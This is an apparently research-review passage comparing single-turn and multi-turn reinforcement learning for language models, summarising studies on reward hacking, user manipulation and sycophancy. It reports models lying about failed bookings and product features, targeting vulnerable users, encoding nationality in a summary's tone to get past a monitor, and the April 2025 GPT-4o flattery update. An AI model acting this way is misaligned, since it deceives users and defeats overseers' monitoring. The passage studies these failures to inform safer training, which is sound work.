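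In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them approved of replies that encouraged it. Each of these conversations had only one turn, so the model could not gain reward by influencing later turns, but it still learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of the users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest.

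Two other tasks in the same study, each with two turns, show which incentives a short horizon would remove. In the first, a ticket booking failed and the model learned to tell users that it had succeeded. Users could not see the error and immediately gave the lie high ratings, so lying would also be rewarded at γ = 0. In the second, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. Much of the reward for this omission arrived a turn later, so training on immediate ratings would remove at least that part of the incentive. Williams and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the users in the second task as unrealistic.

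A short horizon can even favour harmful influence that a longer one would discourage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the service less. A recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

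The same paper also has an example that favours the short horizon, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first attempt, which earns −100, but his tastes then change and each further attempt earns +100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to influence him. A one-step policy would not make the first attempt, because it counts only the immediate −100. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

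Step length also matters, because a very long response leaves a lot of room for single-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. For an agent, that could mean scoring each command separately.

MONA can also reduce performance. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who shared their view would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, that would be a loss with no benefit. Where the reward is unreliable, an overseer cannot easily tell a brilliant plan from one that exploits the reward, and MONA discourages both. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people could not evaluate. They did not recommend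 it for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies the gridworld, where the intended task is to push one box into a hole and the hack is to block a camera and push in two. In data released with the original paper, the policy hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. With approval calculated from an ideal policy, MONA never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced this approval with a learned model that predicted whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The best policy trained this way never hacked either, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low completion rate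 probably reflects insufficient training more than a weak overseer. The lack of hacking is not very reassuring, because a policy that seldom pushes in one box is unlikely to push in two.

### When the score comes from observed outcomes

An overseer's forecast rewards only what the overseer expects to be useful, while a score fitted to logged returns, as in IterPO, rewards whatever was followed by high returns, even if no one understands why.

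Over repeated rounds, this can bring back the incentives that MONA removes. Suppose a developer applied the IterPO procedure to the test-writing task. In the first logs, programs written for trivial tests would score well because almost any program passes them, so the fitted score would favour trivial tests. The policy would then encounter such tests more often and learn that a shorter, wrong program also passes. In the next logs, trivial tests would have even higher returns. Although each update optimises only one response, the rounds together would teach the policy to write trivial tests and then wrong programs that pass them. The same process can also find a good clarifying question that raters undervalue. Whether to use it depends on how much the developer trusts the final score.

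Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in their loan-review task. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

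Under ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. In this artificial data, the model should accept loans for Welsh applicants, and it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for them than for English applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decision often changed too. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

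The researchers then kept the one-step objective but changed how approval was calculated. A frozen copy of a model read each summary and made the decision, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. The policy again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. One-step optimisation was enough because the approval already contained the outcome. In terms of the theorem, the approval now had an arrow from a later context, which restored the path that MONA had removed.

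Another result from the same task suggests that withholding credit for outcomes mattered more than the overseer's judgement. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it favoured references to nationality. The results stayed much the same, probably because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues place forms of approval on a scale by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the model continues, without watching it do so. Further along, the overseer or the model completes the task in a simulator, and the simulated result determines the approval. At the far end, the approval is the real outcome of the whole episode, which recreates ordinary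 reinforcement learning. A human rater who compares two messages and imagines what might follow is close to the second kind of overseer. IterPO is close to the far end, although its scores come from the previous round's policy.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour if another part of the training process optimises over a longer horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this on very small problems. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in its later inputs. In conversation, this includes a policy's effect on its own future contexts.

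In the test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. Cooperation is therefore the better policy if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, and defection is better at γ = 0. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour here, because the agent gives up immediate reward to put itself in a situation with higher rewards, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

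With γ = 0, the simple policy-gradient method REINFORCE passed almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, many agents cooperated, particularly in large populations with frequent selection.

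Each learner still had γ = 0, but the selection process favoured agents that earned more over multiple rounds. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 per round, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5. Selection therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though no agent gets credit for its effect on the next round. A developer who trains several chat models on single responses and then keeps the one with the best scores over whole conversations is selecting in the same way. The effect is likely to be weak with only a few candidates, since the experiments needed large populations to produce a strong one.

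Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed without any selection. At γ = 0 it should learn that defecting earns a higher reward. But the agent cannot see its previous action, and it usually repeats that action. Its estimate for cooperating therefore comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds that followed defection, where the reward is −0.5. This difference can cancel the real advantage of defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. All 30 runs began from a specially chosen state that included one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. GRPO avoids this error because it compares responses to the same context, which all share the same past.

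Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment at every step. If one learner cooperates, another collects the benefit, so cooperating no longer helps a learner survive selection. In most tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although it remained as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

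Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the service showed them what they liked. The researchers built the simulation so that every recommender would change its audience to some extent. Population-based training improved prediction accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Adding context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes.

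Krueger and colleagues think swapping recommenders between copies of the news service is unsuitable because the copies become different over time, and a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. Conversations with different users also become different, so the news service is probably more relevant to chat than the prisoner's dilemma. Training on a fixed dataset is a stricter safeguard, since no response can change a context that the learner will see during that run. The shift can still occur between runs if developers collect the next dataset from users of the deployed model.

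### The same exploits in one turn and in four

If most reward hacking in conversation happens within a single response, single-turn and multi-turn training should produce similar amounts of it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) compared the two in mental-health counselling in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

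In single-turn training, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of the run. The policy had learned habits that the reward model overvalued. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Many replies also asked several questions at once or gave the patient a list of options.

In multi-turn training, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward for each reply was the average of the reward model's scores for all of them. MindEval scores again rose at first and then fell while the reward model's score continued to climb. Some of the exploits were also the same, including the stacked questions and the menus of options. This happened even though the reward model now received the policy's earlier replies as input, which might have reduced hacking because the model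 might give repeated phrases lower scores.

Both kinds of training improved when the researchers added penalties for exploits as they appeared. Every five steps, another language model searched high-scoring replies for bad habits and wrote rules against them, and a judge applied the rules to each new reply. In single-turn training, the final MindEval score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. Scores also stayed high in multi-turn training. The model that wrote the rules also judged MindEval, but two other judges also found that the penalties helped in single-turn training.

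These results show that optimising whole conversations does not fix a faulty reward model. They are much weaker evidence on whether multi-turn training introduces hacks of its own. The instructions for finding exploits specified faults that a judge could identify from a single reply, so the search could easily have missed a plan spread over several turns. Also, when the reward averages separate scores for each reply, single-reply exploits still raise it as much as before.

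*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an exploit that depends on interaction during training. Its agents carry out tasks for a user simulated by a language model. When that model ran at a low temperature, which makes its replies less varied, the agents' training rewards rose faster and higher than with a more varied user. But their real ability at the tasks got worse, because they had adapted to the simulated user's particular habits. More varied simulated users reduced the problem.

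## Evidence from human raters, users and deployed systems

In most experiments so far, a program or a language model supplied the reward. Whether single-turn training serves people well also depends on what human raters judge when they compare responses and on how real users fare with the trained models.

### What people judge when they compare behaviour

Knox and colleagues' argument that a learned reward may really be an optimal advantage relies on an earlier experiment with people. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether summed reward or regret (the shortfall from the best course) better explains human choices. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car scraping a wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has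 happened yet, but the second has less regret if the scrape was the best outcome still possible.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards described to them as dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and cells could also contain coins worth 1 or roadblocks costing 1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

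On choices not used for fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the observed choice, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

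A second analysis included only pairs of routes with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, so they evidently considered where a route left the van. They may not have worked out the best course from there, since a rough sense of the distance to the destination would produce much of the same pattern.

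A learner using either model reached near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but with fewer preferences it did so more often using the regret model.

In chat, the two responses in a comparison share a context, so the two explanations differ only in whether raters count the value of the context that follows. That value was fairly easy to judge in the delivery task, because participants knew the rewards, could see the whole map and faced no randomness. Someone rating a reply to the landlord request, however, doesn't know the user's situation or what the user will say next. Knox and colleagues also expect that training and the rating interface can influence how people choose. The experiment makes it plausible that chat raters look ahead to some extent, but it doesn't estimate how far or how accurately. It also examines only what the labels mean, so it doesn't test single-turn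 training.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

If raters reward a response for what they expect to follow from it, a model can raise its score by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in which raters see a simulated outcome before judging the response.

Their main setting is an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer has to ask. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. Buying a suitable one is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product is worth 1.

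The researchers trained chatbots on comparisons between conversations in two shops. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the customer and made the comparisons. For one chatbot, the model judged the conversations straight away, and for the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. In simulation, training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction while the value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

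In the human study, 200 people recruited online each used one of two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbots, which differed only in when the training judgements were made. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

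| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows almost no difference between the chatbots, although one led people to much worse decisions. With about 100 people per chatbot, the 0.59-point gap in value is more than five standard errors. But there were only ten shopping scenarios, and everyone who asked the same chatbot the same question in a scenario saw the same reply, so the result is less certain for other scenarios than the number of participants suggests.

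This is good evidence that the timing of the judgement matters. It does not show that single-turn optimisation was at fault, because both chatbots used the same training method, DPO, and the hindsight version's improvement came from a better score.

The training judgements came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues checked them against people's judgements in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model agreed with the human majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such tests.

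Seeing one later event is enough in the shop because a single fact settles whether the purchase was good. Other consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees N further steps, the observed difference in value between two policies is within

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

of the true difference, where R is the range of possible rewards per step. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A rater may thus need to see a long way ahead before hindsight gives a reliable comparison.

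Rating with hindsight leaves a chatbot less to gain by impressing the rater, but it also makes the score depend on outcomes, which MONA is designed to avoid. This dependence is fairly safe in the shop, because the chatbot can't change a television's resolution. If the outcome were the user's later mood or opinions, the chatbot could earn reward by changing them.

### A user study of an assistant trained to look ahead

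Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant on the estimated effect of each response on the rest of the conversation. Their "multiturn-aware reward" for a response y in a context x is

MR(x, y) = E[R*(x, y, z)],

where z is the continuation after y and R* scores the whole conversation. R* adds a measure of success at the user's task to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It then subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for length.

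The program estimates the average by sampling three continuations of at most two turns each with a simulated user. Apart from the two-turn limit, MR is a Q-value for the assistant that produces the continuations. Wu and colleagues then optimise MR with PPO or DPO.

In the user study, 201 people from Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. The assistants were an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the same model instructed to ask questions and make suggestions, and CollabLLM, which was trained from that model.

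| | Ordinary model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated the document at least "good" | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Participants who rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Participants who found the interaction highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than with the instructed one. Some users complained that the instructed model kept asking the same questions. Ratings of the ordinary model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the other two rose.

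The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, matches the difference in "very good" ratings, which is in percentage points. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, so this difference has a standard error of about 9 points and is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The conditions also favoured an assistant that draws information out of people, because participants had to exchange at least eight messages and were told to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them in at once.

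None of the three assistants had received the same training with immediate rewards, so the study can show that people preferred the trained model, but not that looking ahead was the reason. CollabLLM was trained on similar tasks, and its reward included an engagement rating that was highest for asking all the relevant questions. It could have learned to ask questions for that reason alone.

A simulated experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the causes. On document editing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead with three immediate rewards, one of which combined the same measures of success, length and engagement. The forward-looking rewards gave better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement, although a language model played the user in both training and testing. One coding example shows the same trade-off as the landlord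 example. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated a response that wrote the code at once, with several unrequested steps, above one that asked what the user wanted. The forward-looking reward scored the question much higher.

On a set of questions about short stories, the trained assistant asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked more questions when it had no need to, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

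### When a task arrives in pieces

People often begin with an incomplete request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on such conversations, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They split 600 tasks in programming, databases, tool use, arithmetic, captions and summaries into pieces. For example, a simulated user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the detail about losses might say three hours, when the correct answer is five.

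Models performed 39% worse on average when the pieces arrived one per turn than when the original request came in a single message, even though a model could make several attempts and succeeded as soon as one was correct. Models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording was not the main problem.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Across ten runs of each task, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Minimising the randomness of the models' output did not solve this, because a small difference in an early message could still change everything after it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

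Further tests with two models help show where the trouble starts. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the information arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with every message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

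In the fourth row, the last message lists all the information the model needs. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than when it gets the same list without an earlier conversation, so the earlier turns must be lowering its score. Laban and Hayashi suspect that the models answer too soon and then rely on their own mistaken attempts.

Translation was an exception, as neither model's score dropped when a document arrived two sentences at a time. Each sentence could largely be translated on its own, so an early response did little to make later ones harder.

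These findings are consistent with single-turn training, which doesn't reward a model for waiting until the user has said more. A model trained this way on other people's transcripts also gets little practice at recovering from its own wrong guesses. But Laban and Hayashi tested finished models with different and partly undisclosed training histories. They did not vary the training, so we can't tell from their results whether its objective is the cause.

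The 39% figure describes models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, and doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 perform. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in smaller open models. On long summaries, for example, Qwen3 4B scored 0.75 when given the whole request at once and 0.56 when given it over several turns.

### Training on complete questions

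Two studies from 2026 did vary the training. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on complete mathematics problems, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and any other with 0, and then gave them problems in pieces. After training, the models were more likely to answer an incomplete question directly and less likely to ask for the missing facts or express doubt. Since each model is compared with itself before training, this is fairly direct evidence that single-turn training on complete questions encourages early answers.

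It did not make the models worse at multi-turn problems overall. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them rose from 35.4% to 47.2%, probably because it had become better at mathematics.

Wang and colleagues then removed one or two facts from some of the training problems. On these problems, a model earned 1 if it asked a question, discussed the problem, hedged or declined to answer, and 0 if it attempted a solution.

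| Accuracy on problems given in pieces | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.0% | 35.4% |
| Trained on complete problems | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Trained on complete and incomplete problems | 32.8% | 55.4% |

The gain over standard training is about 22%. The paper describes it as 75%, but that is the average gain over the untrained models.

The improved method is still single-turn, because no simulated user replies to the model's questions. The habit of answering too early therefore came from both a set of problems that never called for a question and a score that rewarded only answers. A developer can fix both without giving credit for later turns. But the new score is crude, because it rewards a refusal as much as a useful question.

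Chen and colleagues studied recovery from a bad start. They selected conversations in which the model failed on problems it usually solved when given all the facts at once, and asked GPT-4o to classify the errors. GPT-4o attributed between 70% and 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies. Final answers usually followed the reasoning of the previous reply closely, about as often when that reply was misleading as when it was sound.

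The training method RLSTA uses conversation histories in which the model does worse than it would with all the facts in one message. It trains the model only on its final response. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus if the original model would have been likely to write the same response after seeing all the facts at once. The bonus pulls the model towards the reasoning it would have used without the misleading history.

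| Qwen3 4B | Before training | GRPO with a reward for correctness | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, facts added in turn | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Code, facts added in turn | 37.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, user corrects wrong facts | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

The training data contained only mathematics, so the gain in code suggests that the model learned something general about using the conversation history. As with COBALT's failed programs, training on suitable contexts produced a large improvement even though the earlier responses received no credit. This suggests that fixing the drop in performance across turns may not require optimising whole conversations.

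Chen and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on problems given in pieces. It did slightly worse than the Llama model it was trained from, scoring 43.3% against 44.3% in mathematics and 21.4% against 22.3% in code. RLSTA scored 65.4% and 30.9%, but it had the advantage of having trained on mathematics problems of the same kind. The simulated user also supplied every fact whether or not the assistant asked, so CollabLLM had little to gain from asking questions. In the writing study, by contrast, much of the information the assistant needed was known only to the users.

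### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, more detailed explanation, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

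A thumbs-up usually records what a user thinks of one message soon after reading it, so the episode is consistent with a policy that greedily maximises a short-sighted score. Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training a model on simulated ratings of this kind. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in its explanations it does not compare the model with a version that lacked only the new reward. Crediting each message with later ratings too might not have helped, since a user who enjoys flattery may keep rewarding it.

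OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial based on immediate satisfaction can miss this kind of fault, as it would have in the shop experiment.
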